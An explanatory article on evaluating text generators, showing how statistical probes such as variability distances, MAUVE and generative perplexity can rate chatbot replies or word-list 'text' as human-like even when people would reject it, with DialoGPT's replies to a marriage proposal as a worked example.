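# When generated text matches human statistics but people would not accept it

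## Matching human text and being accepted by people

A text generator is a computer program that responds to an input by writing text, such as a conversational reply, a translation or a story. Developers evaluate these programs in two ways. They can compute a number from each text, such as its length or its distance from other texts, and compare that number's distribution over generated texts with its distribution over human texts. A number used this way is called a statistical probe. They can also ask people whether the generated texts are acceptable. Probes cost less than human judgements, so developers may be tempted to rely on good probe scores instead. In *What Comes Next?*, Giulianelli, Baan and colleagues (2023) built probes for how much replies vary, and warned that a generator could match many statistical properties of human text while none of its probable responses were "humanly-accepted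 as a whole".

### Distributions over responses

Most current text generators rest on a language model, a neural network that takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The network alone writes nothing. A decoding algorithm picks a token, appends it and runs the network again. Unbiased sampling draws each token with exactly the probability that the network assigned; greedy decoding always takes the likeliest token; beam search carries several partial responses forward and keeps those with the highest overall probability. Many systems also set a temperature T, which divides the network's raw scores z before they become probabilities:

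p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature of T = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A lower T concentrates them on the most likely tokens, and a higher T spreads them more evenly.

A network and its decoding algorithm together define a probability distribution p(y | x) over whole responses y to a prompt x. Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, explain p(y | x) as the relative frequency that response y approaches as the generator runs repeatedly on x. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, borrow a term from economics and call the generator a lottery over all possible output texts.

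Changing the decoding algorithm changes the distribution of text that the same network produces. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) asked Google's chatbot Meena, "Why do you like the ocean?" Sampling produced ten distinct answers, including one about snorkelling and one about the smell. Beam search produced ten variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." and "Why don't you like the ocean?" Per token, the network assigned each of these variations a higher probability than any of the sampled answers.

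People's responses to a prompt also form a distribution, q(y | x), but nobody can write it down. Giulianelli and colleagues call it "implicit or even hypothetical". Responses vary because people may want to do different things with a reply, such as agree or ask a question back, and because they may word the same thing differently. Researchers can only study the distribution through samples, which they collect by asking several people to respond to one prompt, and how they ask affects the replies. For the dialogue data in the 2023 study, two or three annotators each wrote one to three alternative replies, under instructions to avoid short generic ones. The five human replies to a prompt are therefore not quite a sample of what people say in conversation.

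Sampling one model many times also does not resemble sampling many people. In an experiment on how readers interpret words like "only", *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports nearly identical responses from run to run at T = 1, because the model had put almost all its probability on a single response. Raising the temperature only partly helps. In a word-association task, *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) found that every model's responses varied less than those of a sample of 100 people at every temperature tested, and one large model, Qwen, hardly varied even at T = 2.

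With samples from both the model and people, researchers can compare the model's responses to each prompt x with people's responses to the same prompt. This requires several human responses per prompt, which few datasets contain. More often, researchers pool all the responses and compare statistics over the whole corpus. MAUVE, a widely used score, compares texts this way by measuring how much two sets of them overlap in a language model's feature space.

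### Judgements of acceptability

A response is acceptable when people judge that, as a whole, it fits its context. Linguists often use the word more narrowly. Wang, Kelly and Reitter (2019), in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, ask whether a single sentence is natural, well-formed or grammatical. A sentence can meet that standard and still be a rude or irrelevant reply.

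The oldest way to collect such judgements is to ask people for ratings. In the data that Wang and colleagues used, five crowd workers rated each sentence from 1 (incomprehensible) to 4 (perfect), and the sentence's score was the average. Averaging treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, and one rater's 3 as equal to another's. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that when two systems are close in quality, average ratings can rank them in the opposite order to the raters' own preferences.

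Participants can compare two texts instead of rating each one on a scale. In *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (Golan, Siegelman and colleagues, 2022), participants saw two sentences and chose the one they would be more likely to encounter in the world. Because both sentences were on the screen, the choice depended less on what participants had seen in earlier trials. But this method only ranks the two texts, and both may be bad.

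Researchers can also measure acceptance with a yes-or-no question, which sets a threshold. Adiwardana and colleagues asked crowd workers whether a reply makes sense in its conversation, and told them to answer no if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong. Workers agreed 76% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The verdict on any one reply is therefore noisy, but the share of "yes" answers over many replies is steadier. Ilia and Aziz similarly ask whether a response is adequate to its prompt, and let a person, a trained classifier or a large language model answer.

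Acceptability differs from grammaticality, which concerns only whether a sentence follows the rules of the language, and from probability. Noam Chomsky's 1957 example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, and it was highly improbable when he coined it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, give a formal account of why the two come apart. They write the probability of a string s as a sum over the messages m that somebody might want to express, and over whether the writer expresses the message correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

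P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) · P(g | m) · P(m)

A language model can therefore give a common message with an error a higher probability than a rare message without one. GPT-2, a model from 2019, assigns "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons. Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and tried to separate them using transformations of probability. None scored above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. On pairs that differ only in the error, the same models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Models may well hold more grammatical information than their output probabilities show. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), a classifier that uses a model's internal representations separates grammatical from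 ungrammatical sentences relatively well where log-probability fails.

People's judgments can also directly contradict a model's probabilities. Golan and colleagues replaced words in natural sentences, one after another, until two language models ranked two sentences in opposite orders of probability. GPT-2 assigned "Anybody can behead a rattles an an antelope" a log-probability of −40.45, against −64.92 for "You can reach his stories on an instant". All ten participants who saw the pair chose the second sentence, although GPT-2 agreed with people best of the nine models in the study. Larger models do not reliably avoid this problem. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) tested 35 newer base models (models without training as assistants) on pairs of sentences, such as one in which a car gets a parking ticket from an explorer, which is odd, and one in which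 it gets the ticket from a brake, which is impossible. In the hardest condition, every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time, and smaller models often did better than larger ones.

### What a close fit guarantees

None of this makes fit irrelevant to acceptance, and the link between them can be stated exactly. Let a(x, y) be 1 if people accept response y to prompt x and 0 if they do not. The acceptance rate of a generator on that prompt is the sum, over all responses, of probability times acceptance:

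A(p) = Σ_y p(y | x) · a(x, y)

Ilia and Aziz estimate this quantity by sampling responses and calculating the share that a judge finds adequate. The acceptance rate of people's own replies, A(q), is defined in the same way.

The total variation distance e between p and q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of responses. It equals half the sum of |p(y | x) − q(y | x)| over all y. The accepted responses are one such set, so the acceptance rates A(p) and A(q) cannot differ by more than e. The same limit holds when acceptance is graded. If a(x, y) is the share of people who accept y, then A(p) − A(q) is the sum of (p(y | x) − q(y | x)) · a(x, y) over all y. This sum is largest when a is 1 wherever p exceeds q and 0 everywhere else, and it then equals e.

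Suppose people accept 92% of human replies to some prompt, and e = 0.05. They will then accept between 87% and 97% of the model's replies. The rate is 87% if the model shifts five percentage points of probability from replies that everyone accepts to replies that everyone rejects.

The bound also gives a minimum for e when the acceptance rates are known. If people accept none of the model's replies and 92% of the human ones, e must be at least 0.92. So in the case that Giulianelli and colleagues imagined, the model's replies and people's replies barely overlap, even though the probes match.

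A high acceptance rate is weak evidence that generated text matches human text. Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial bot that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Crowd workers found 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a conversational model of the time whose replies are more like a person's.

The guarantee is hard to apply because nobody can measure e for free text. Ten replies from one group of people and ten from another may have no sentences in common, even when both groups answer from the same distribution, so comparing raw strings would make the groups look unrelated. Researchers therefore use a probe, which compresses each text into something comparable. This compression can hide differences between the distributions. Under the data-processing inequality, which *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*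 (2012) states as a lemma for total variation, applying any function, even a randomised one, to draws from two distributions can never increase the distance between them. If the word counts of model and human replies differ by 0.3 in total variation, the replies themselves differ by at least 0.3. If the word counts match, e can still be anything from 0 to 1.

Suppose people are asked "Can you feed my cat on Sunday?" Half reply "Sure, leave me the key" and half reply "Sorry, I'm away that day". A generator that always replied "Cats make a decent soup" would have e = 1 and match the human word counts exactly, because all three replies have five words.

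Like a probe, a yes-or-no judgement compresses the text drastically. The bound on acceptance is therefore an instance of the data-processing inequality; *Fano's inequality for random variables* (2017) gives the form for averages of quantities between 0 and 1, which covers graded acceptance. The gap on the probe and the gap in acceptance are each at most e, but neither limits the other unless the probe's value determines whether people accept the text. In that case, the judgement is a further compression of the probe, and the gap on the probe caps the gap in acceptance. Word counts and distances between sentences are far from determining acceptance. Giulianelli and colleagues suggested that measures of affect, toxicity or readability could replace their probes, which can be read as an attempt to get closer to meeting this condition.

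Automatic measures that use the whole distribution may do better. Perplexity on held-out human text measures how well a model predicts what people wrote, and it depends on the probability of every token rather than on a summary of the text. Adiwardana and colleagues trained many versions of Meena and compared each version's perplexity with the average of two human judgements, whether its replies made sense and whether they were specific to the conversation. Perplexity accounted for 93% of the variance in that average. But they held the decoding method fixed, and changing it can make replies much worse without affecting the network's perplexity, as when beam search ruined the answers about the ocean.

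### Where the gap opens

Four weaknesses in the comparison let a generator score well on fit and badly with people.

Measures of variety may be too coarse a probe because they capture how much responses differ from one another but not what the responses say. Ilia and Aziz illustrate this with imaginary systems that answer "What is a date?", a question with several good answers. Two systems give equally varied answers, but only one of them gives adequate answers every time. A third mostly repeats the same nonsense. Entropy over the meanings of the answers does not distinguish the two varied systems, and it makes the third look fairly certain.

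Corpus averages can hide failures on single prompts. If someone randomly reassigned a corpus of human replies among the prompts, every statistic of the pooled replies would stay the same, but nearly every reply would no longer fit its prompt. Real cases are less extreme. *Beyond Averages* (2026) compared language models with people in a survey about shopping. For brand choice, several models reproduced the human pattern across conditions with correlations above 0.85. Across the whole survey, though, the models' responses within a condition tended to cluster at one typical value, while people's responses were more spread out.

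The samples people judge are often too small to reveal rare failures. Giulianelli and colleagues used ten generated responses per prompt and at most ten human ones, and the researchers interviewed for *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) often looked at five to ten outputs. If a generator produces an offensive reply 5% of the time, there is a 60% chance that ten samples will contain none. Even if people accept all ten, the true rejection rate could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. Ilia and Aziz found that five samples were generally enough to predict on which prompts a model's answer could be trusted. Catching rare failures takes many more, and Reif and Yang's interviewees considered those rare outputs disproportionately important for safety.

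Finally, the human text may contain responses that people reject. In a study by Adiwardana and colleagues, crowd workers judged 94% of human replies to fixed prompts sensible, and 97% of those in free conversation, so even a perfect copy would include a few replies that people don't find sensible. People accept less of the text from social media. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) showed crowd workers about 100 utterances from each of nine dialogue sources, and the workers rated about 13% of those from Reddit as uncomfortable even for a human to say.

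Raters were stricter with machines. They judged that a machine could not truthfully say about 20% of the Reddit utterances, such as a claim to have cried at a film, or about half of the one-line personas that many chatbot datasets use. The samples are small and the ratings predate today's assistants, so the exact shares matter less than the shift in standard. This shift undercuts the total-variation bound's assumption that one acceptance function a(x, y) applies to both human and machine text, because the same sentence can be judged differently once the reader knows that a machine is speaking. By these ratings, a generator that matched the Reddit data exactly, with e = 0, would say something that no machine could truthfully say in about one reply out of five. Counting words or grammatical errors would not find those replies, since Gros and colleagues measured almost no correlation between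 either count and the ratings.

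## A chatbot's replies to a marriage proposal

Giulianelli and colleagues' own test data contains a small example of the problem they warned about. One of their dialogues ends with a marriage proposal. They sampled replies from DialoGPT, a chatbot from 2020, and these differed from human replies about as much as the human replies differed from each other, which is a good fit by the study's standard. Yet one reply began "I don't need your love", and in another the chatbot thanked the speaker and went on to talk about a plot.

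### Distances between replies

Each probe in the study starts from a distance k between two texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The lexical distance is the number of words the two texts do not share, divided by the total number of words in both. The syntactic distance is the same fraction for pairs of neighbouring parts of speech, such as a determiner followed by a noun. "The dog barked" and "A train arrived" therefore have a syntactic distance of 0 and a lexical distance of 1. For the semantic distance, a neural network called Sentence-BERT turns each text into a vector, with similar vectors for sentences with similar meanings. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

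For any prompt x, a researcher can draw the two texts in three ways. Write Y for a human reply and Ŷ for a generated one, with a prime for a second, independent draw:

H(x) = k(Y, Y′)   (human variability)

M(x) = k(Ŷ, Ŷ′)   (self-variability)

C(x) = k(Ŷ, Y)   (cross-variability)

Each of these is a distribution of distances, with one value for every pair of replies. H is the target for both M and C. Many older metrics give a generated text a higher score the closer it is to a human reference text, so a smaller C scores better. Giulianelli and colleagues instead want a generated reply to be as far from the human replies as another human reply would be.

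They compare the distributions in two ways. The difference of means, μ_M − μ_H, is positive when the model's replies vary too much and negative when they vary too little. The Wasserstein-1 distance is the average amount the values in one distribution would have to shift to turn it into the other. For two lists of equal length, it can be computed by sorting both and averaging the absolute differences between values in the same position.

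Suppose three people answer "Shall we order pizza?" with "Yes, good idea", "Yes, I'm hungry" and "No, I'm full". The first two answers share one word, so four of their six words do not match and the lexical distance is 4/6, or 0.67. The second and third share only "I'm", so their distance is also 0.67. The first and third share no words, so their distance is 1. H therefore contains 0.67, 0.67 and 1, with a mean of 0.78.

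If a model answers "The train left", "The bus stopped" and "My bus crashed", its replies also have distances of 0.67, 0.67 and 1, so M matches H exactly, although no reply has anything to do with pizza. C does show the problem, because no generated reply shares a word with a human one. All nine distances are therefore 1, and the mean of C exceeds the mean of H by 0.22. The Wasserstein distance is also 0.22, because two thirds of the human distances would have to rise by 0.33 to match C, and the rest are already 1.

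The two comparisons agree here because every shift goes in the same direction, but they can disagree. If half of all people answer "yes" and half answer "no", then H is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and its mean is 0.5. If a model answers "maybe later", "maybe tomorrow", "maybe Friday" and so on, never repeating itself, then M is exactly 0.5 for every pair. The difference of means is 0, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. Giulianelli and colleagues added the Wasserstein distance because some of the distributions they observed had several peaks, as in the "yes" and "no" case.

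### Results on four tasks

Giulianelli and colleagues found four English datasets with at least five human responses to each prompt:

- 500 news sentences, each with translations into German by ten translators
- 2,000 sentences that ten crowd workers each rewrote in simpler language
- 759 story prompts from a Reddit forum, with between 5 and 92 stories each
- 1,028 short conversations with five alternative replies each

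They used a different model for each task and drew ten samples per prompt.

They also varied the decoding algorithm. Besides unbiased and lower-temperature sampling, they tried three methods that exclude some tokens at every step. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold, so the set grows when the probability is spread over more tokens. Locally typical sampling keeps tokens whose surprisal (the negative logarithm of their probability) is close to the average surprisal under the model's distribution at that point, which can exclude the most likely token.

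A Wasserstein distance of 0.08 means little without a baseline. The researchers therefore split the human responses to each prompt into two groups and measured how far the distances within one group differed from those within the other. This human control is the Wasserstein distance when both sides are people. They could not calculate it for dialogue, because five replies are too few to split.

The table gives the averages Giulianelli and colleagues report for unbiased sampling. Each cell lists the lexical, syntactic and semantic distances, in that order.

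| Task and model | Mean of M minus mean of H | Wasserstein distance, C to H | Wasserstein distance, human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, OpusMT | −0.25 / −0.15 / −0.13 | 0.07 / 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.04 / 0.03 |
| Simplification, Flan-T5 | −0.04 / −0.05 / −0.02 | 0.05 / 0.06 / 0.03 | 0.04 / 0.05 / 0.03 |
| Stories, GPT-2 | 0.00 / +0.07 / 0.00 | 0.05 / 0.08 / 0.08 | 0.03 / 0.03 / 0.05 |
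| Dialogue, DialoGPT | +0.06 / +0.04 / +0.06 | 0.08 / 0.09 / 0.10 | not available |

The translation model varied far too little and the simplification model slightly too little. The two models for open-ended tasks varied too much, although the excess for stories was almost entirely syntactic. Every model came close to the human target on cross-variability. With unbiased sampling, the average Wasserstein distance was below 0.1 on all tasks. Most other decoding settings gave similar values, but a temperature of 0.5 raised the syntactic figure for stories to 0.18. In his doctoral thesis, *Neural Models of Language Use* (2023), Giulianelli describes the systems as, overall, "well calibrated to human levels of variability".

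The "yes" and "no" case shows how the translation model could do so badly on M and so well on C. A model that always answers "yes" is at distance 0 from half of the human answers and distance 1 from the other half, so C matches H perfectly even though the model never varies. Something similar happened with a sentence about companies that had "reacted cautiously" to hiring. Ten translators rendered the phrase in six ways, while all ten samples from OpusMT contained "vorsichtig reagiert". The translators' six versions included this wording, and a reader who saw any one of the samples would have no reason to object to it. A model can therefore fit human self-variability poorly and still produce acceptable text.

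### The replies to the proposal

Giulianelli and colleagues drew ten replies to a marriage proposal from DialoGPT with nucleus sampling. They present the dialogue as an example of good fit on cross-variability, but when they read the replies, they found a few incoherent, some dispreferred and some negative in affect. They quote one of each kind.

In the incoherent reply, the chatbot thanks the speaker and continues, "It's not a question of the strength or weakness of the plot." The speaker had not asked about a plot, and it is hard to think of a relationship in which this would answer a proposal. The dispreferred reply is "If you want to have a hug?" In the reply with negative affect, the chatbot begins "I don't need your love" and then says it trusts the other person "will do the same".

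"Dispreferred" is a term from conversation analysis, a field in which researchers study recordings of everyday talk. Giulianelli and colleagues cite Stephen Levinson's 1983 textbook *Pragmatics* for it. People can accept or decline an invitation, an offer or a request. Accepting supports the relationship between the speakers, while declining, the dispreferred reply, puts it under some strain. Pillet-Shore's *Preference Organization* (2017) reviews more than 45 years of research on how people handle this difference, including Anita Pomerantz's 1984 work on agreeing and disagreeing.

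Two of her examples are replies by the same woman, Ann, to invitations from her friend Bella. When Bella invites her to visit sometime, Ann says "I would like to" before Bella has quite finished speaking. When Bella invites her for coffee that same morning, Ann first lets out a breath and a laugh. She then says "Well", calls the offer awfully sweet, and says she doesn't think she can make it because she has an advertisement in the paper and must stay near the phone. Her reason presents her as unable to come rather than unwilling. In *The Timing and Construction of Preference*, Kendrick and Torreira (2015) describe how preferred responses, like Ann's acceptance, come quickly and take simple forms, while dispreferred ones, like her refusal, come after a delay and often include a preface, a qualification or an account.

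The term does not describe what the speaker privately wants. Ann might have been glad of an excuse. It also does not mean that the reply is bad, since careful refusals are an ordinary part of conversation. People refuse marriage proposals too. Hoplock (2016), in *Will she say yes?*, compares rejected proposals with accepted ones, and *Rules of engagement* (2022) analyses 374 first-person accounts of both kinds from online forums. Neither sample shows how common refusals are, but a chatbot that reproduced the full range of human replies would sometimes have to refuse.

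The form of a refusal matters more. Pillet-Shore notes that a quick refusal without softening or explanation can sound rude, and that an acceptance after a pause can sound reluctant. "I don't need your love" refuses immediately, without hedging or giving a reason, which is how people normally accept. "Oh, I'm so fond of you, but I don't think I'm ready to marry anyone" declines just as firmly and would offend far fewer people. The hug is harder to judge because it neither accepts nor refuses. A person might offer a hug to soften a refusal that both people already expect. Whether the reply would be kind or absurd depends on the conversation.

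Current models have a similar weakness when they refuse users' requests. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) reports that about 90% of their refusals are explicit. None of the models hedged, and on average only 3% of refusals opened with an explanation. A request to an assistant differs from a proposal, and there may be good reasons to be firm, but the models still leave out most of what Ann did for Bella.

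### Why the distances miss the bad replies

Self-variability does not measure the content of the replies, so the ones about trains and buses passed. Ten human replies to an unrelated question would score as well on M as DialoGPT's ten if they were equally varied.

Cross-variability compares generated replies with human ones, and it showed that the replies about trains and buses differed from them. It could do so because the three people had used some of the same words. The largest possible distance is 1, so the mean of C can exceed the mean of H by at most 1 − μ_H. If μ_H is 0.9, even the most irrelevant replies can produce a Wasserstein distance of only 0.1. If the people had answered "Yes, good idea", "I'm starving" and "No, had lunch late", which share no words, H would always be 1, and the replies about trains and buses would fit perfectly on C as well.

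This ceiling matters most in dialogue. Giulianelli and colleagues measured more human variability there than in any other task, on all three distances, and many pairs of human replies shared no words or syntactic patterns. Some of that variety may arise because annotators who wrote several replies to one conversation could deliberately make them different. The measure is less able to detect a bad reply when human replies differ more.

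Bad replies can stand out more in semantic distance, because two replies can share a meaning without sharing a word. But the probe pools all the pairs for a prompt, so a few bad replies have little effect on the result. Suppose human replies to the proposal are on average 0.7 apart in meaning, eight of the ten generated replies fit perfectly, and the other two are so irrelevant that they are at distance 1 from every human reply. The Wasserstein distance between C and H is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06, which is better than DialoGPT's average of about 0.09 over all the dialogues.

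*Reducing multidimensional two-sample data to one-dimensional interpoint comparisons* (Maa, Pearl and Bartoszyński, 1996) showed that two distributions are equal exactly when the distances within the first, within the second and between the two all have the same distribution. Here, if M and C both match H, the model's replies have the same distribution as people's replies. The result depends on certain conditions, which later work has adjusted, as *A Two-Sample Test Based on Averaged Wilcoxon Rank Sums over Interpoint Distances* (2024) notes.

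For text, the reason is easy to see when the distance is 0 only for identical replies. Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities that the model and a person give reply y. Two generated replies are identical with probability Σ p(y)², two human replies with probability Σ q(y)², and a generated and a human reply with probability Σ p(y)q(y). If M, H and C have the same distribution, these three numbers are equal, and so

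Σ (p(y) − q(y))² = Σ p(y)² − 2 Σ p(y)q(y) + Σ q(y)² = 0.

A sum of squares is 0 only if every term is 0, so p and q are the same and their acceptance rates are equal.

But this argument depends on how often two replies are word for word the same. Identical replies are rare in open conversation, and a sample of ten generated and five human replies will usually contain none. With samples this small, a researcher can only check whether the distances between replies are roughly as large as they should be. This is a much weaker test, and DialoGPT passed it on the proposal.

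### A business call

The same measure did pick out bad replies elsewhere. Giulianelli and colleagues report 15 dialogues, out of 1,028, in which the Wasserstein distance between C and H was above 0.2 for words, syntax and meaning alike. In one of them the last speaker says, "I've got a business call that I really need to take." The five human replies were "Okay! Please.", "Well! Go on.", "Sure, why not!", "Sure! Go ahead." and "Yes! Sure." DialoGPT mostly produced long statements, such as "You don't need a business call. You need a friend".

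All five people replied by telling the caller to go ahead. The proposal may have allowed for more kinds of answer, but this situation called for only one, and DialoGPT did not give it. The researchers attribute the poor fit to the model's choice of dialogue acts, which are the things a reply does in a conversation, such as agreeing, asking or advising.

Yet even these five replies are less alike than they look. If only words count, their average lexical distance is 0.85, and a set of replies with no word in common with them would exceed that by just 0.15, which is below the threshold of 0.2. If punctuation marks also count, the average falls to 0.56, and a set of replies can exceed it by more than the threshold. The full stops and exclamation marks may therefore be a large part of why DialoGPT's replies failed. The human replies are also unusual for the dataset, whose instructions asked for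 at least eight to ten words and gave "Sure" as an example of what to avoid. If the annotators had followed these instructions, their replies would probably have had less in common, and DialoGPT's might have passed.

A poor fit can also have little to do with the quality of the writing. One story prompt asked for an entry in a history book about a fictional world, and told everyone who replied on the forum to use the same world. People read one another's entries and reused details from them, so their stories were similar. The stories by GPT-2, which had only the prompt, differed much more from each other and from the human ones. The researchers attribute this to the missing context. A reader who saw only one of those stories would not know that context was missing.

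### What the example can support

The researchers judged DialoGPT's replies to the proposal themselves, without asking raters, and write that such outputs "may be perceived as inadequate". Few people would defend the reply about the plot, but they could well disagree about the hug. The researchers also do not say how many of the ten replies had faults. They write only "a few" and "some", so several may have been fine. This makes the example milder than the case they warn about, in which people accept none of a model's probable responses.

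They picked the dialogue to illustrate a point, and it remains unknown how often replies are bad despite a good fit. To find out, someone would have to collect judgements on a random sample of the 1,028 dialogues and compare them with the distances. There is also no human control, so nobody can say whether DialoGPT's fit on this dialogue is as good as the fit between two groups of people would be.

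DialoGPT is also an old, small model. (The paper's text names the medium-sized version, but its tables and Fernández's slides, *Large language models & human language processing* (2024), name the large one.) A current assistant would be very unlikely to answer a proposal with a remark about a plot. The variability of its replies would probably differ too. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) found that, on Reddit conversations, every base model it tested gave more varied continuations than the version of the same model trained to follow instructions. *CogGym* (2026) measures how much a model's answers on rating scales vary when it responds to the same item many times. GPT-5.2's variability was 72% of the variability among people, Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 38% and Claude Opus's was 10%.

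Conversation may still be a special case. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compares generated and human text on 67 linguistic features in five registers, or kinds of language use. In four of them the models mostly varied less than people, but in spoken conversation they varied more, as DialoGPT did in 2023. Linguistic features and distances between replies are different measures, so the 2026 result at most partly confirms the earlier one.

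The model's age matters less to why the probes failed. The ceiling on C follows from the definition of the distance, and M does not use the prompt, whichever model produced the replies. A better model would produce fewer bad replies for the probes to miss, but a developer relying on the probes could not tell that the model was better.

### Quality metrics in place of distances

Giulianelli and colleagues would still compare generated replies with human ones when replacing the distances between texts with measures of affect, toxicity or readability. Because a metric f of this kind scores one text at a time, the researcher would score every generated and human reply to a prompt, then compare the two sets of scores as before, for instance with the Wasserstein distance.

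They add that the metrics may be asymmetric. A chatbot that insults people less often than other people do has departed from human behaviour, but few developers would want to correct it. The Wasserstein distance penalises both directions equally. If F_p(t) is the share of generated replies that score at most t, and F_q(t) is the same share for human replies, it can be written as

W = ∫ |F_p(t) − F_q(t)| dt.

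A one-sided version counts only the values of t at which more of the generated replies than of the human replies score above t:

W⁺ = ∫ max(0, F_q(t) − F_p(t)) dt.

When the score measures toxicity, W⁺ is 0 if a chatbot's replies are no more toxic than people's at any level, however polite the chatbot is.

The three replies that the researchers quote are a first, informal test of the idea. A measure of affect should give "I don't need your love" a low score, so the reply would stand out if the five human replies were all delighted. A gentle, regretful refusal would stand out too. If one person in ten would turn down the proposal, there is a 59% chance that five human replies include no refusal, and the comparison would then count against the chatbot for something that people do. All three replies would probably pass a toxicity test, since none contains an insult or a threat. They would also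 pass a readability test, because the words are common and the sentences short.

The reply about the plot is the clearest failure, but it would probably also score well on affect, because it opens with thanks and stays calm throughout. It fails because it does not fit the proposal, and a score computed from the reply alone cannot measure that fit. If a film producer had asked the chatbot whether a script was too weak to save, the same reply would have been tolerable, and all three scores would have been the same.

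## Word lists and word salad that score like human text

DialoGPT's reply about the plot consisted of ordinary English sentences and would have been acceptable after a different prompt. Two papers describe text that would not be acceptable after any prompt, yet comes close to human writing on summary statistics. Franca and Tong (2026) built such text on purpose in *Hacking Generative Perplexity*. In *Kathleen Writes*, Fountzoulas (2026) came across it while adjusting the decoding of a small language model.

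### Generative perplexity and repetition

To compute a model's perplexity on human text, a researcher needs the probability that the model assigns to each text. For diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right, that probability is very hard to compute. Researchers who build these models therefore swap the roles. They let the new model write, and measure how well a second, fixed model (usually GPT-2 large) predicts the result. For a generator G, a scorer R and texts x of L tokens, this generative perplexity is

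GenPPL = exp( −(1/L) Σ_x G(x) log R(x) )

A perplexity of 17 means that, for the scoring model, each token is about as hard to predict as a draw from 17 equally likely tokens. Researchers treat lower values as better. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion from Snapshots* (2026), for example, links them to higher perceived fluency.

The sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy of G under R, and it splits into two parts:

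−Σ G(x) log R(x) = H(G) + KL(G‖R)

The first part, H(G) = −Σ G(x) log G(x), is the entropy of the generator. It is 0 if the generator always writes the same text, and it grows as the texts vary more. The second part, KL(G‖R) = Σ G(x) log(G(x)/R(x)), is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 only when G and R are the same distribution. If the score were only the divergence, the best generator would be a copy of the scorer. Because the score also includes the entropy, a generator can beat a copy by writing less varied text. A generator gets the lowest possible score by writing the scorer's most probable text every time.

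Suppose there are only three possible texts, and the scorer gives them probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. A generator that copies these probabilities has a cross-entropy of 1.04. One that always writes the first text has a cross-entropy of −log 0.5 = 0.69, which is better. Franca and Tong show that the score improves steadily as the generator moves from copying the probabilities to repeating the first text, so a developer who follows the score would have no reason to stop before the generator writes only that text.

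Researchers in the field know that repetitive text can score well, and many also report unigram entropy, which measures how evenly a single text spreads its tokens:

H_uni(x) = −Σ_v f(v) log f(v)

Here f(v) is the share of the tokens in x that are v. The unigram entropy is 0 for a text that repeats one token, and log 240 = 5.48 for a text that uses 240 different tokens equally often. *Generative Frontiers* (Pynadath, Shi and Zhang, 2026) reports that most values for OpenWebText, a large collection of web pages, are between 5.2 and 5.7.

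Pynadath and colleagues also give a reason for using generative perplexity and unigram entropy together. Cross-entropy minus entropy is the divergence, so if two generators have the same entropy, the one with the lower generative perplexity is closer to the scorer. But the entropy in that equation is H(G), which measures variation between whole texts, while unigram entropy measures variation among the tokens inside one text. Pynadath and colleagues assume that both rank generators in the same order. The assumption fails for a generator that writes one long, varied text again and again, because H(G) is then 0 however many different words the text contains. A better second score would not help if it is also computed on one text at a time. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported*, prove that a generator with at most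 two different texts can always reach the best trade-off between two such scores.

### Four samplers without training

Franca and Tong turned this weakness into a test. They wrote four simple procedures that produce text from word counts alone, without a neural network:

- Top-k draws every token at random from the k most common tokens of the corpus, in proportion to their frequency.
- Mirror draws the first half of a text in this way and then copies it as the second half.
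- Periodic lists the k most common tokens in order of frequency and starts again from the top until the text is full.
- Phrase bank strings together random picks from the most common five-token sequences.

The generated text does not make sense. Part of the Periodic list reads "want world good right same between take", and the phrase bank produced "a matter of time before open flights to US on in India".

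The table gives the scores from the paper's June version for texts of 1,024 tokens, with word counts taken from OpenWebText. The second row shows scores for a conventional language model that generates text from left to right.

| Source of the text | Generative perplexity | Unigram entropy | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 17.2 | 5.48 | 1.000 |
| Language model trained on OpenWebText | 40.2 | 5.61 | 0.919 |
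| Top-k, 64 tokens | 99.9 | 3.78 | 0.004 |
| Mirror, 5,000 tokens | 50.6 | 5.14 | 0.006 |
| Periodic, 400 tokens | 21.6 | 5.97 | 0.004 |
| Phrase bank, 5,000 phrases | 60.7 | 4.63 | 0.012 |

In that version, the fixed list of 400 tokens beat every trained model on generative perplexity. When Franca and Tong reran the benchmark for a revision in October, the list's perplexity was even closer to that of human text (19.6 against 17.1), and its entropy was 5.93.

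A word list can score close to human text because the score averages a first pass that is much harder to predict than human writing with repeats that are much easier. A text of 1,024 tokens goes through the list about two and a half times. GPT-2 can predict almost nothing on the first pass, but afterwards it only has to continue the pattern. As a rough calculation, if it predicted the repeats perfectly, a score of 19.6 would mean that the first 400 tokens were, on average, each as hard to predict as a random draw from about 2,000 tokens.

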